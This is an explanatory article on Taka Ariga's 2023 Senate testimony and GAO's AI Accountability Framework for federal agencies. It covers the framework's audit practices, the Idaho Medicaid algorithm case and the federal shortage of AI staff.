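# Taka Ariga's 2023 Senate testimony on accountability in federal use of AI

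## What was the testimony, and what did Ariga tell the Senate?

On 16 May 2023 Taka Ariga, then chief data scientist of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs about how federal agencies should account for their use of artificial intelligence. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress. It can examine how an agency runs a programme, publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot make the agency comply. If an agency ignores the recommendations, Congress can question it at a hearing or pass a new law.

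Ariga was GAO's first chief data scientist. According to the National Press Foundation, he also directed GAO's Innovation Lab and helped build analytical tools for its auditors, after executive jobs at Deloitte, Ernst & Young and Booz Allen Hamilton. He has since left that post, and GAO's web page for the testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), now lists him as "Former Chief Data Scientist".

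Federal agencies were already using AI for many kinds of work when Ariga testified. An executive order of December 2020 has required each agency to compile a yearly inventory of its AI uses and to publish it as far as is practicable and lawful. In *Testimony of Lynne E. Parker*, the computer scientist Lynne Parker (2023) counted twenty departments and agencies that had catalogued their uses by 10 May 2023. The uses she described include routine tasks, such as processing paperwork, answering customers through chatbots and scheduling maintenance, as well as scientific work such as predicting the paths of hurricanes.

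### The hearing

The official record of the hearing is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), S. Hrg. 118-686. The committee's chairman, Michigan Democrat Gary Peters, had convened an earlier hearing on AI that March, which covered the technology's promise and risks in general. This was his second that year.

On the day Ariga testified, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Sawlani, writing for the trade body SIIA, noted that Altman drew most of the attention. The senators questioning him wanted to know whether the government should license and police AI companies. Peters's committee had a narrower subject, the AI systems that the government itself buys, builds and runs.

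Peters (2023) gave two examples of harm from government algorithms in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*. Researchers had found that an algorithm the tax service used to choose whom to audit was wrongly more likely to pick Black taxpayers than white ones, and the government had lacked the data and training to notice. At least a dozen states had also used algorithms to decide who qualified for disability benefits, and thousands of people lost help they relied on, with little chance of learning why or how to appeal. Peters said the committee would discuss inventories, continuing audits and purchasing standards as remedies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets binding rules for agencies' use of AI, planned to publish draft guidance that summer.

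The five witnesses were Ariga; Parker; Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford; Richard Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho who had represented disabled people in a suit over one of those benefits algorithms; and the writer Jacob Siegel.

### The written statement

*Artificial Intelligence* (Ariga, 2023; GAO-23-106811) is a statement of ten pages and two appendices that summarises two reports GAO published in 2021. The first, the AI Accountability Framework, sets out 31 practices for managing and auditing AI systems. The second examines how the government might recruit more digital staff, with a new academy as one option. Ariga did not report any new agency audits or ask Congress for a new law. A footnote mentions two audits then under way but gives no findings from either.

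The evidence behind the statement is mostly expert opinion. GAO based the framework on a two-day forum of 23 experts in September 2020 and a literature review, and had programme officials and specialists independently validate the practices. For the staffing study, it held a single roundtable in October 2021 with technology and data chiefs from across the government and some people from universities and nonprofits. These methods are a sensible way to write a checklist, but they don't measure how well a given agency manages its AI, and senators could not have learned that from Ariga's May 2023 statement.

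Both reports are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Ariga wrote nothing about generative AI in his statement, though he delivered it on the same day another committee was questioning the head of OpenAI.

In the May 2023 testimony, Ariga wrote about the framework, the staff shortage and the experts' discussions, but not about AI tools in GAO's own work. GAO incorrectly states on a web page about AI that the testimony "described how GAO uses AI". GAO most likely confused it with Ariga's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a statement to a House committee the following January whose subtitle begins "GAO's Work to Leverage Technology".

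The argument of the 2023 statement starts from speed. AI is changing so fast, Ariga wrote, that the government "cannot afford to be reactive" to its complexities, risks and consequences for society. An agency that waits for a scandal and then repairs the damage is being reactive. To see what acting earlier would involve, it helps to know the four phases into which he divided the life of an AI system:

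- **Design**, in which an agency settles what the system is for and how it should work.
- **Development**, in which engineers collect and process data, build one or more models and validate the result.
- **Deployment**, in which the agency puts the system to work.
- **Monitoring**, in which staff keep assessing the system's effects and, if necessary, retire it.

Mistakes can enter at any of these points. A benefits algorithm may be unfair because of data someone chose during development, years before the first applicant complains. Ariga did not think engineers could catch every mistake. They can check that a system solves the intended problem with suitable data, but he also wanted lawyers, subject specialists and the people a system affects to help develop it.

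Ariga then turned to verification. Under federal guidance, AI was already supposed to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and Ariga considered robust, independent audits important for ensuring that agencies met those goals. He called this a "trust but verify" equation. Auditors needed a blueprint for examining an unfamiliar technology. "More importantly", he added, the organisations that build, buy and deploy AI needed to know how others would evaluate it. An agency that knows in advance what an auditor will ask for can keep the right records from the start, which is much easier than reconstructing them later. However, the experts at GAO's forum had warned of obstacles: too little technical expertise, a limited grasp of how AI systems reach decisions, and poor access to key information when an agency buys a system from a company.

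In the last step of his argument, Ariga described a "critical mass of digital expertise" as the foundation for solving the accountability problem, because an agency without skilled staff can neither manage an AI system responsibly nor make good use of an auditor's findings. The point about auditors' findings is more an inference from his text than a claim he made outright, but his argument depends on it. GAO's staffing study covered "digital services" workers, including people who build websites and online forms as well as AI specialists, and it examined recruitment by agencies, not recruitment of the auditors who would check on them. Ariga therefore made a plausible case that agencies need more skilled people, but offered much less evidence on whether oversight bodies have enough of their own.

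### What he said aloud

Ariga put more weight on disclosure when he spoke at the hearing than in his written statement. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that he said his "number one priority" was disclosure where AI had affected discretionary decisions, in which an official has some latitude. The written statement contains no such ranking. Its nearest equivalent is a transparency practice that calls for outsiders to be able to get information about a system's design, operation and limitations. General information about a system does not tell people who have lost a benefit that it helped decide their case, and they need to know that before they have any reason to ask how the system works.

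Ariga told the committee that it is "the digital-ready workforce that will make such disclosure effective", and that such a workforce would keep humans "in and never out of the AI loop". He has a point, because somebody in the agency must recognise that a tool shaped a decision and be able to explain how. But skilled staff would not have been enough for Eppink's clients in Idaho. Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023) recounts that they could not challenge the state's decisions because they had no access to the proprietary system behind them. They needed a right to see that system, which depends on law and on the contract with the vendor.

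Within a month, Peters and two Republican senators, James Lankford and Mike Braun, took up the idea of disclosure by proposing the Transparent Automated Governance Act. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the bill would force the government to explain when it uses AI to make decisions affecting Americans.

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked Ariga about the safety risks of AI systems. The Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government’s role* (2023) includes her question but no answer from him. Hassan also asked Parker about national safeguards, and the article quotes Parker's reply that the country needed "an approach to be able to govern that responsible use of AI".

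### Parker and Ho

Parker, who had been the founding director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office, made ten recommendations. The first was that Congress should require every agency to use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. Starting from the inventories, she reasoned that a model that maps forests does not threaten people's rights in the way that a model used to decide benefits might, so agencies should first assess the risk of each use and then add controls where the risk is more than insignificant. She argued that they could begin immediately, without waiting for OMB. She also wanted a chief AI officer in charge of this at each agency, and a council of those officers to coordinate across the government.

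The committee heard about two federal frameworks from witnesses on the same panel, NIST's from Parker and GAO's from Ariga. Neither witness mentioned the other's framework in written testimony. The two frameworks don't quite compete, since GAO wrote its framework for auditors as well as managers, but an official who had listened to both witnesses might still have wondered which to consult first. Parker's proposal had one clear advantage, because she asked for a legal requirement, whereas Ariga wrote only that GAO "looks forward to seeing" agencies use its framework.

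In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, the Stanford professor Daniel Ho (2023) said the biggest obstacle was getting technical talent into government. He praised a Social Security Administration tool that lets judges check draft decisions for some 30 kinds of error. But his research team found that agencies had a poor record of meeting their existing obligations. Eighty-eight percent had failed to submit required plans on their authority to regulate AI, and a report on the government's AI hiring needs, due in July 2022, had still not appeared. Parker thought inventories were making federal AI "increasingly transparent", but Ho called the same effort inconsistent.

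This was the hearing's closest thing to a measurement of compliance, and it supports Ariga's worry that guidance alone does little. It is less clear whether it supports the diagnosis he shared with Ho. Filing a plan takes a competent official and an enforced deadline, so a shortage of engineers is unlikely to explain most of the missing plans. Ho's team identified gaps in leadership and strategic planning as well as capacity, and he and Parker both recommended chief AI officers.

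### Paul's objection

Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, said it was "a mistake to concentrate on the technology and not the concentration of power", in remarks that Gibson Dunn recorded. He did not object to AI itself, provided that the government respected fundamental rights. But he feared that agencies were already watching and suppressing lawful speech in the name of fighting disinformation. He said AI would make this "easier for the government to do" and "harder to detect" (James, 2023, *Sen. Paul issues dire warning about government use of artificial intelligence*, for the Kentucky radio station WUKY).

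Siegel's testimony supported him. In an adapted version, The American Mind's *Black-Boxing Democracy*, Siegel recalled his 2012 deployment to Afghanistan, where the military had become very good at building databases while the war went badly. He argued that officers had turned political questions into questions of data and lost sight of what victory meant. He feared the same at home, and even claimed that the government's "primary use" of AI had been to censor information. The inventories Parker described suggest otherwise, but an agency may lawfully leave things out of them, so they cannot establish what it does in secret. Siegel did not think abandoning AI was realistic or even desirable, since China would take the lead.

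Nine days later, Paul laid out his evidence in an op-ed, *Keep Artificial Intelligence Out of Government Surveillance* (Paul, 2023). He cited more than 500 federal contracts and grants since 2020 relating to misinformation or disinformation, some for software that scans the internet for harmful "narratives". He also quoted the American Civil Liberties Union, which is seldom his ally, on the Biden administration's expanding programmes to monitor social media.

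By then, the technology policy blog Techdirt had already published a scornful reply to him. *Rand Paul Loses The Plot* (2023) objected that the government had never used filters to take down comments it disliked, and that officials had at most told platforms that some posts seemed to break the platforms' own rules. It added that if the government did censor people, the constitutional violation would be the same with or without AI. The reply answers the charge of censorship well, because paying for software that detects a claim is not the same as removing the claim. It is weaker on surveillance. Reading everyone's posts used to take more staff than any agency had, and cheap automated reading changes what is feasible even if the law stays the same.

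Parts of Ariga's statement bear on the worry about detection, though he was not replying to Paul. Under GAO's framework, an agency should write down what a system is for and who is responsible for it, assess privacy, comply with the law (including the First Amendment) and give outsiders information about how the system operates. An auditor with those documents would have a fair chance of finding a monitoring programme that an agency preferred not to discuss. GAO answers to Congress, not the president, so its audits are also a modest check on executive power.

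Ariga did not address power itself. Auditors using his framework largely take a programme's purpose as given and check whether the system serves it. The performance practices, for example, aim for results "consistent with program objectives". A tool for finding disfavoured opinions could have clear goals, reliable data and excellent records. It might still fail on legality or on the agency's stated values, but Paul and the agencies disagreed on those very points, and an auditor's checklist will not resolve them. The kind of disclosure Ariga put first does not solve the problem either, because an agency can attach a notice about AI to a decision denying someone a benefit, but it sends nothing to someone whose posts it merely reads.

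Paul may even see Ariga's main remedy, hiring more experts, as part of the danger. In July 2023, he opposed a bill before the committee that would install chief AI officers. The Washington Times (2023) reported his prediction that the people who got those jobs would be the same ones "who think it's OK to take down constitutionally protected speech".

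## What does GAO's framework ask of an agency, and how does an auditor use it?

GAO published the AI Accountability Framework on 30 June 2021 for federal agencies, state and local governments, companies and advocacy groups. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under each principle, GAO lists key practices that an organisation should follow. Each practice comes with questions for managers and auditors to consider, and with audit procedures that auditors or outside assessors use to collect and judge evidence.

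In *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*, an article from the defence electronics association AFCEA, Ariga called the framework "really the first of its kind" to bring lofty aims "down to the practices, procedures and questions level". That slightly overstates its novelty, since GAO itself cites a guide to auditing machine learning that the national audit offices of five European countries had published the previous October. But most AI guidance at the time stopped at principles such as fairness and transparency, which an auditor cannot check without knowing what to ask for.

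### How GAO wrote it

Work on the framework ran from February 2020 to June 2021. Ariga and his colleagues reviewed 68 publications and held 34 interviews, including some with officials from 15 federal agencies, departments and offices of inspectors general (the auditors inside agencies). GAO also held a forum in September 2020 with 23 experts from 20 organisations, including Google, IBM, NIST and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The experts included Daniel Ho, who testified alongside Ariga in 2023.

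GAO also drew on two of its own rulebooks. The Government Auditing Standards, or Yellow Book, cover how auditors should gather and weigh evidence. The Standards for Internal Control, or Green Book, cover how managers should keep a programme under control, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and fixing problems promptly. Much of the framework applies these ordinary management practices to AI, and so will be familiar to any government auditor.

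GAO's staff compiled a list of practices from all this material. They called a practice "key" if at least two independent sources had described it as important for implementing an AI system. They also considered whether it was relevant to the two rulebooks, and used their professional judgement.

The two-source rule keeps out ideas that only one expert supports, but it does not show that a practice works. Showing that would require comparing systems whose managers followed the practice with systems whose managers did not, and GAO made no such comparison. Two mentions is also a low threshold with 68 publications and 23 experts to draw on, and a reader cannot tell a practice that barely met it from one that everybody recommended. The sources are also not always as separate as "independent" implies. GAO cites both Singapore's model framework for AI governance and a World Economic Forum guide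 that is a companion to it.

The validation has a similar weakness. Ariga described it as independent in his Senate statement, but the framework's methods appendix shows that GAO sent the draft to the forum's participants and some reviewers inside GAO. The participants were independent of GAO, but they were checking a document based partly on their own remarks, so a fresh panel would have been a better test.

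GAO acknowledged that the framework does not cover every possible principle or set an acceptable level of performance, and that some practices will not apply to some systems. It also noted that the framework has no specific criteria for assessing cybersecurity or privacy risks, although one practice calls for assessments of both.

### The 31 practices

| Principle | Level | Key practices |
|---|---|---|
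| Governance | Organisation | 1.1 Clear goals; 1.2 Roles and responsibilities; 1.3 Values; 1.4 Workforce; 1.5 Stakeholder involvement; 1.6 Risk management |
| Governance | System | 1.7 Specifications; 1.8 Compliance; 1.9 Transparency |
| Data | Model development | 2.1 Sources; 2.2 Reliability; 2.3 Categorisation; 2.4 Variable selection; 2.5 Enhancement |
| Data | System operation | 2.6 Dependency; 2.7 Bias; 2.8 Security and privacy |
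| Performance | Component | 3.1 Documentation; 3.2 Metrics; 3.3 Assessment; 3.4 Outputs |
| Performance | System | 3.5 Documentation; 3.6 Metrics; 3.7 Assessment; 3.8 Bias; 3.9 Human supervision |
| Monitoring | Continuous monitoring | 4.1 Planning; 4.2 Drift; 4.3 Traceability |
| Monitoring | Continued or wider use | 4.4 Ongoing assessment; 4.5 Scaling |

Most of the governance practices mean what their names suggest, and the one on workforce connects the framework to GAO's staffing study. Under the practice on clear goals, an auditor should also determine whether the AI system does its job better, and more ethically and equitably, than the conventional methods the agency already had. An auditor could therefore find that an agency did not need its AI system, even if the system is accurate and well documented.

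Variable selection means choosing which facts about each person or case a model uses, such as age or income. An agency should record how it chose them, and in particular why it kept or dropped sensitive ones such as race. Even if an agency drops race, a zip code may carry much of the same information. Forum participants also pointed out that an agency with no data on race cannot find out whether its system works differently for different racial groups. According to one participant, some organisations avoid collecting such data because they fear liability under discrimination law and would rather not know. Adding variables freely can lead to overfitting, in which an overcomplicated model fits quirks of its training data and then does badly on new cases.

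Enhancement, the last practice on developing a model, covers artificial or filled-in data. An agency might generate artificial records to protect privacy, or estimate missing entries. It should be able to explain why and check that the resulting data still represent the people the system serves.

Documentation, metrics and assessment each appear twice under performance, so the count of 31 is slightly inflated. A component is one part of a system, such as a single model or the hardware it runs on, and GAO wants agencies to test the components separately and then test the whole system. For example, one model might read handwritten benefit forms and a second might use the results to predict who is eligible. Each may do well on its own test data, but the second could still make serious errors if it was trained on clean, typed records and then receives the first model's misreadings.

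GAO's framework borrows three arrangements for human supervision from the Singapore framework. A doctor who considers a program's suggested treatment before deciding is "in the loop". A driver who lets a navigation system choose the route, but can override it, is "on the loop". Humans are "out of the loop" when nobody can step in, as with Mayhem, a program that finds and repairs software flaws by itself and won a US defence research contest in 2016. Ariga's remark to the senators about never leaving humans out of the loop was stricter than GAO's framework, which bases the right amount of supervision on a system's purpose and on what could go wrong.

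Auditors should also collect assessments of how staff and the system divide the work. These are useful because an official who has to approve hundreds of recommendations a day oversees the system in name only.

The last two monitoring practices, ongoing assessment and scaling, apply to systems that seem to be succeeding. Under ongoing assessment, an agency should keep checking whether a system is still useful and decide in advance what would lead it to retire the system. One forum participant said a model trained on 2019 traffic patterns might have been useless in 2020, when the pandemic had emptied the roads. Scaling means using a system more widely, in new places or on new problems, and an agency should first identify the conditions, "if any", under which that would be appropriate. GAO had reported in 2020 that many medical AI tools are first developed for one health system, whose patients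 may differ from patients elsewhere.

### Following one practice through

Under practice 4.2, an agency should "establish the range of data and model drift that is acceptable". Data drift is a change in the statistical properties of a system's input data, compared with its training data. Model drift is a change in the relationship between the input data and the system's predictions.

A hypothetical system that flags suspicious claims for disaster aid could undergo both data drift and model drift. If far more young people begin to apply than in the past, the data have drifted. Model drift occurs if the pattern the model learned no longer holds. For example, a recent change of address may have been a fair sign of fraud in the past, but after a hurricane most people with a new address are honest claimants who lost their homes, and the model will flag the wrong people.

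If drift goes outside the acceptable range, the agency may need to retrain the component. GAO gives no figure for this range, and no single figure would suit every system, because the range should depend on a component's purpose and the risks it poses. How often the agency checks for drift should also depend on the component. A phishing detector needs more frequent checks than a model that recognises everyday objects in photographs, because phishing tactics change quickly.

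GAO then asks whether the agency has established an acceptable range for drift, whether that range is based on a risk assessment and suits the particular use, and "what mechanisms have been developed to detect data and model drift."

The audit procedures have the same three steps for every practice: collect, review and interview. For drift, the auditor collects the monitoring plans and any other documents that specify the range and describe how the agency set it. The auditor reviews these and statistical tests to assess whether the range is appropriate for mitigating risk. The auditor then interviews the people who monitor the system, such as developers, quality assurance engineers, programme managers and data scientists.

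Auditors using the framework collect documentary evidence and testimony. GAO also recognises physical evidence, which auditors get by inspecting or observing something directly. Under the Yellow Book, an auditor needs enough evidence to support a finding, and the evidence must be relevant, valid and reliable. Documents are useful partly because auditors can check testimony against them. In the disaster aid example, a manager might say in an interview that staff retrain the model as soon as its accuracy drops, while the monitoring log shows that accuracy had been dropping for five months before anyone acted.

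An auditor can easily find that an agency never set a range, but judging whether a range is sensible is much harder. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that GAO evaluates an agency's reasons for choosing an accountability method rather than prescribing one. That flexibility lets one framework cover very different systems, but it also means that two competent auditors could disagree about the same range.

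### The Idaho benefits case

The case Richard Eppink described to the senators is a good one for trying out the framework, though this is an illustration, not a GAO finding. In K.W. v. Armstrong, adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts to their support under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. According to ACLU of Idaho's *U.S. Congress to Hear Testimony about ACLU Idaho Medicaid Lawsuit* (2023), the state had based the cuts on secret algorithms and formulas, and a federal court ruled its system unconstitutional in 2016. Courthouse News reported the plaintiffs' complaint that Idaho considered its method "a trade secret", although the Medicaid Act requires the state to keep it "open to public inspection".

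An auditor using the framework could easily have found the secrecy. Under practice 1.8, on compliance, the auditor compares an agency's actions with the laws that apply to it, and the plaintiffs in this case could cite a law that required openness. Practice 1.9, on transparency, covers what people affected by a system can learn about it, and GAO suggests surveying or interviewing them to find out. That practice alone would have been less decisive, because forum participants wanted transparency without infringing developers' intellectual property, and Idaho could have defended its trade secret on that ground. Practice 1.5, on involving stakeholders, is close to the ACLU's request that people affected by such systems be "integrally involved" in developing and assessing them.

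The complaint was about a flaw in the system as well as secrecy. Gibson Dunn recorded Eppink's testimony that the flaw had cost people their funds, but not what the flaw was. An algorithm that GAO describes in the framework itself is therefore a better example for showing how an auditor might find a technical fault.

Health care organisations used an algorithm to identify patients who would benefit from extra care. Although its developers had left out race, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that Black patients were at higher risk of bad health outcomes than white patients with the same risk score. The developers had used health care spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients tended to spend less than equally ill white patients, so the model gave them lower risk scores and identified too few of them for extra care.

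Several practices could have exposed this fault if the auditor had applied them correctly. Practice 2.2, on reliability, requires valid data, which in GAO's usage means data that measure the concept they are supposed to measure, and spending does not measure need. Practice 3.6 requires metrics that fit a system's goals, and accuracy in predicting costs does not fit the goal of finding sick people. Practice 3.8, on bias, calls for comparing results across demographic groups. This is the most direct way to find the fault, but the comparison has to use health. If the auditor had compared predicted spending with actual spending, the model might well have passed, because it had learned to predict spending. An auditor who looked only at variable selection could have been reassured to see that the developers had excluded race. Practice 4.2, on drift, would not have helped, because the model was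 wrong from the start.

None of the 31 practices gives a person a way to contest a decision. The closest is a question under practice 3.7 about how much people affected by a system can test it and give feedback. Appeals do come up in the appendix on the forum, where participants said auditors should ask for records of the appeals process and check whether the agency resolves cases promptly. One participant's organisation took five years to resolve disputes, and another's had a seven-year backlog.

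Oddly, appeals did not become a key practice. In the framework, "forum participants" means that more than one person raised a point, so appeals seem to have had the two sources they needed. GAO does not explain the omission, but it may have counted the forum as a single source, or considered appeals evidence of good governance rather than a separate practice. An agency could follow all 31 practices and still offer no appeal, unless a law required one, in which case an auditor could raise the matter under compliance.

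In Idaho, the courts gave people a remedy. In September 2023, ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported that a federal judge had refused to let the state keep secret its procedures for another assessment tool, the Supports Intensity Scale, which 20 states and the District of Columbia use. The court later stood by that decision, and Idaho Medicaid agreed to finish a new budget system, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The litigation was slow. Eppink said in May 2023 that his side had been fighting the department "for over a decade", though the September release dates the suit to 2015. An audit might have exposed the problem sooner, but an auditor reports on a programme and cannot restore anyone's benefits.

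### Vendors and voluntary compliance

Forum participants also warned that a company may treat its source code as a trade secret and refuse to show it to auditors, for fear that someone will copy the product. The company may hold training data, such as patients' medical records, that it cannot release without violating people's privacy.

GAO says an agency buying an AI system should use the contract to secure appropriate access to the data, the models and their parameters (the settings that determine how a model behaves). Ariga and his colleagues cite Canada as an example. Its government keeps the right to examine and test automated decision systems, including proprietary parts, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, with safeguards against leaks.

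This is sound advice for new purchases, because an agency has the most leverage before it signs. It has much less with a contract already in force, or with a standard product that the vendor sells to thousands of other customers. GAO also put the advice in its explanation of practice 1.6, on risk management, instead of making it a key practice. The audit procedures for 1.6 include assessing whether the agency has checked that vendors' information is complete and accurate, but not whether the contract has an access clause, so an auditor who worked only from the checklist could miss the lack of one. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee returned to purchasing four months after Ariga testified, in the hearing *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023).

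Participants said that most AI systems are hard to analyze directly, even when an auditor has all the software and data, and one warned that auditing the code could take up to five years. A quicker method is to run test cases through a system and check whether the results stay within limits the agency has set. The auditor needs only permission to run the system, so an agency that cannot get the source code should at least insist on that permission.

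The framework's other weakness is that agencies don't have to follow it. *Senate Witnesses Call For AI Transparency* (Broadband Breakfast, 2023) reported that witnesses at the 2023 hearing wanted Congress to impose stronger transparency requirements. GAO can, however, use the framework in its own audits. When the framework came out, Ariga said GAO already had "a number of ongoing engagements" involving AI in national security, homeland security and justice, and FedScoop added that inspectors general at other agencies were interested in using it. An agency that ignores the framework therefore risks an embarrassing public report, but only if an auditor examines its systems.

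An auditor can also hold an agency to its own documents. Forum participants listed an agency's stated requirements and objectives among the standards auditors may apply, along with existing law and established technical frameworks. Once an agency has written down how much drift it will accept, it cannot easily dismiss a finding that it let a system drift further. This gives a wary agency a reason to commit to as little as possible. Practice 1.1 partly guards against that, since auditors should check whether an agency's goals are specific and measurable, and can criticise vague ones.

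## Does the government have the staff to follow it?

To follow the framework, an agency needs people who can decide how much drift to accept in a model, question a vendor's data and explain a model's results to an auditor. GAO has listed gaps in the government's scientific and technical skills among its high-risk problems since 2001. In his Senate statement, subtitled *Key Practices to Help Ensure Accountability in Federal Use of AI* (2023), Ariga wrote that each agency was coping on its own with a shortage of digital expertise.

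### The roundtable

Most of his evidence came from GAO's *Digital Services* (2021) (GAO-22-105388), a study requested by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. On 13 October 2021, GAO held a half-day online discussion with 15 people. Twelve worked for federal bodies such as the Treasury, the Department of Agriculture and the Federal Trade Commission, mostly as technology or data chiefs. The other three came from New York University and two nonprofits. Nobody came from the Defense Department, and only one participant worked for an audit office, the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services.

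One participant's agency had more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills. GAO did not name the agency or say how many digital jobs it had in total, so readers cannot tell what share were vacant.

Low pay was one obstacle. Two participants said digital jobs started as low as GS-9 on the federal pay scale, which in 2021 meant a base salary of $46,083, or $65,180 around San Francisco. Hiring was also slow. One participant said it took nine months on average, and that a recent appointment to a digital leadership post had taken 19 months. Caps on staff numbers could force an agency to use contractors even when it had money for employees, and outdated technology kept staff from using their skills.

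To keep AI staff, agencies need suitable work and technology as well as competitive pay. One agency hired people for AI jobs but had no projects or suitable technology ready when they arrived, and most of them left because they had too little relevant work. The same agency had earlier tried fixed-term appointments, but those employees left for better-paid jobs in industry when their terms ended. Ho gave the senators a similar example of a Stanford doctoral student in AI who gave up on government because an agency had decades-old software and lacked the advanced chips he needed.

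All this is opinion and recollection. GAO did not ask participants to speak for their agencies, and technology chiefs have an interest in saying that the government needs more technologists. They are more believable on the obstacles, which they had met themselves, than on the size of the shortage. Measuring the shortage would require comparing the number of skilled people each agency needs with the number it has. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, was supposed to estimate the need for AI staff in the overdue report that Ho complained about. According to Gibson Dunn, Ho cited an estimate at the hearing that the public sector needed about 40,000 more IT workers, but that figure concerned cybersecurity. The shortage is very likely real, since GAO's later reviews of AI use and purchasing also reported staffing problems, but neither Ariga nor Ho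 could tell the senators how large it was.

### The digital services academy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed the academy in March 2021. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* describes an accredited university that would be modelled on the five military academies but train civilians for every federal department. A new independent agency would run it with public and private money, and a board drawn from several agencies would decide which skills the government needed.

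Federal News Network reported that students at the academy would pay no tuition and would owe five years of civilian service, starting at grade GS-7 and rising to GS-11. The first class of about 500 would enrol three to five years after Congress authorised the academy.

The commissioners argued that the government could not solve the problem by recruiting harder, because the country had too few technologists. In 2020, the country had more than 430,000 open computer science jobs and only 71,000 new computer science graduates. The shortage is a good reason to train more people, but a new university is a slow way to do it. If Congress had authorised the academy in 2021 and it had offered four-year degrees, the first graduates would have started work in 2028 at the earliest, and the agency with 2,000 openings could have hired the first four classes by itself.

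Roundtable participants thought a master's programme might serve better than an undergraduate one, because agencies needed people with advanced skills in leading projects and curating data. They also suggested a combined degree lasting four or five years. The commission's pay plan supports the case for a master's programme, because academy graduates would have started at GS-7, two grades below the lowest level participants mentioned for digital staff. They would have been more junior than the people agencies were trying to hire. A master's programme for people who already had a first degree would probably also have produced graduates sooner.

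GAO reported these views but did not endorse an academy. When the study came out, Ariga told the trade news site Nextgov (2021) that an academy "can be one potential long-term path" and that agencies could also retrain their existing staff.

Congress had already chosen a smaller program by the time Ariga testified. Nextgov's *Gillibrand subs military-services style cyber academy idea for DOD scholarship program* (2022) reported that Gillibrand, who had supported a campus, now proposed Defense Department scholarships at existing universities. Students could receive up to five years of tuition, room and board, and would then have to work for the department for the same length of time. Her spokesperson called the plan "more a bridge" to a campus, which remained her long-term goal. The scholarships became law that December, and AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1535* (2022) lists AI among the fields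 they cover. Ariga did not mention the law when he described the academy to the senators five months later.

The law called the new arrangement the Cyber and Digital Service Academy, but it is a scholarship programme with no campus. Smitley (2026), who manages it, writes in *DoW Cyber Service Academy Updates* that the department set up the programme in 2000 and that Congress has renamed it several times, most recently dropping "and Digital". Smitley counted 75 new and 117 returning scholars in the 2025 cohort. Under an expansion passed in 2023, the department was to provide 1,000 scholarships by the 2025–26 school year, according to Finger Lakes Daily News. Smitley's total is less than a fifth of that target, though it covers recruits and may leave out awards to existing staff. Almost all the graduates must work in defence, so the programme does little for the agencies that decide who gets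 benefits or whom to audit for tax.

### Quicker routes

According to MeriTalk, Parker recommended making more use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which she called a quick way to bring in people from universities and industry. The Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and certain other organisations, but not from ordinary companies, so recruits from industry would mostly have to come as fellows.

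In her written testimony, Parker focused on permanent hiring. She asked OPM to finish creating an official job category for AI, which would help agencies recognise qualified applicants when few universities offer AI degrees. Ho recommended partnerships between universities and agencies, along with career paths that give technologists work related to their expertise. He noted that fewer than 2 percent of new AI PhDs were going into government and 65 percent into industry.

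Borrowed experts could start within months, whereas an academy would take years to produce graduates. But they leave, which is a problem under the framework because its monitoring practices apply for as long as a system is in use. Someone on a two-year loan might set a good range for drift and leave before the system drifts out of it. Roundtable participants raised a related concern about interns, who need permanent digital staff to train and supervise them. Parker's exchanges would therefore work best for designing and documenting a system, provided the agency has permanent employees to take it over.

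But temporary jobs can lead to permanent ones. The US Digital Corps, a two-year federal fellowship for early-career technologists, began in 2021. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared technology and helped launch the fellowship, reported that 97 percent of the 2022 cohort stayed for the two years and that 95 percent of graduates planned to remain civil servants. GSA was describing its own programme, and some graduates who planned to stay may not have done so, but this is still a much better result than the fixed-term hiring that the roundtable participant described.

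Peters also wanted to train managers. Five days before the hearing, he and Mike Braun introduced the AI Leadership Training Act, which would have had OPM run a yearly course for federal managers and supervisors on how AI works, what it is good for and how to reduce its risks. The course might have helped officials who approve AI systems ask better questions about them, though it would not have produced any engineers. The committee approved the bill and filed its report on 2 November 2023, according to GovInfo's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Leadership Training Act*. The Lobby News' *AI Leadership Training Act* (2023) lists no vote by the full Senate or the House, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

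In June 2025, Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, reintroduced a House bill with a similar aim. FedScoop reported that the bill would extend an existing course for purchasing staff to supervisors, managers and frontline technology workers. The House sent it to committee the day Mace introduced it, and Congress Docket's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* (2025) shows no later action.

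### Cuts in 2025 and recruitment in 2026

President Trump froze civilian hiring when he returned to office in January 2025, as part of an effort to shrink the government and cut its costs. That March, the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies, after judging its work non-critical. These decisions worsened the shortage in at least some places, though the total number of technologists the government lost is hard to determine.

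The effect on new recruits is clearer. CyberCorps, a scholarship programme started in 2000, pays for students' degrees in return for government work in cybersecurity. It had placed more than 4,500 people by late 2022. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reported that the freezes had left many scholars in debt, even though they had studied as agreed. OPM told CyberScoop that it was committed to the programme and would urge agencies to use it once that autumn's government shutdown ended.

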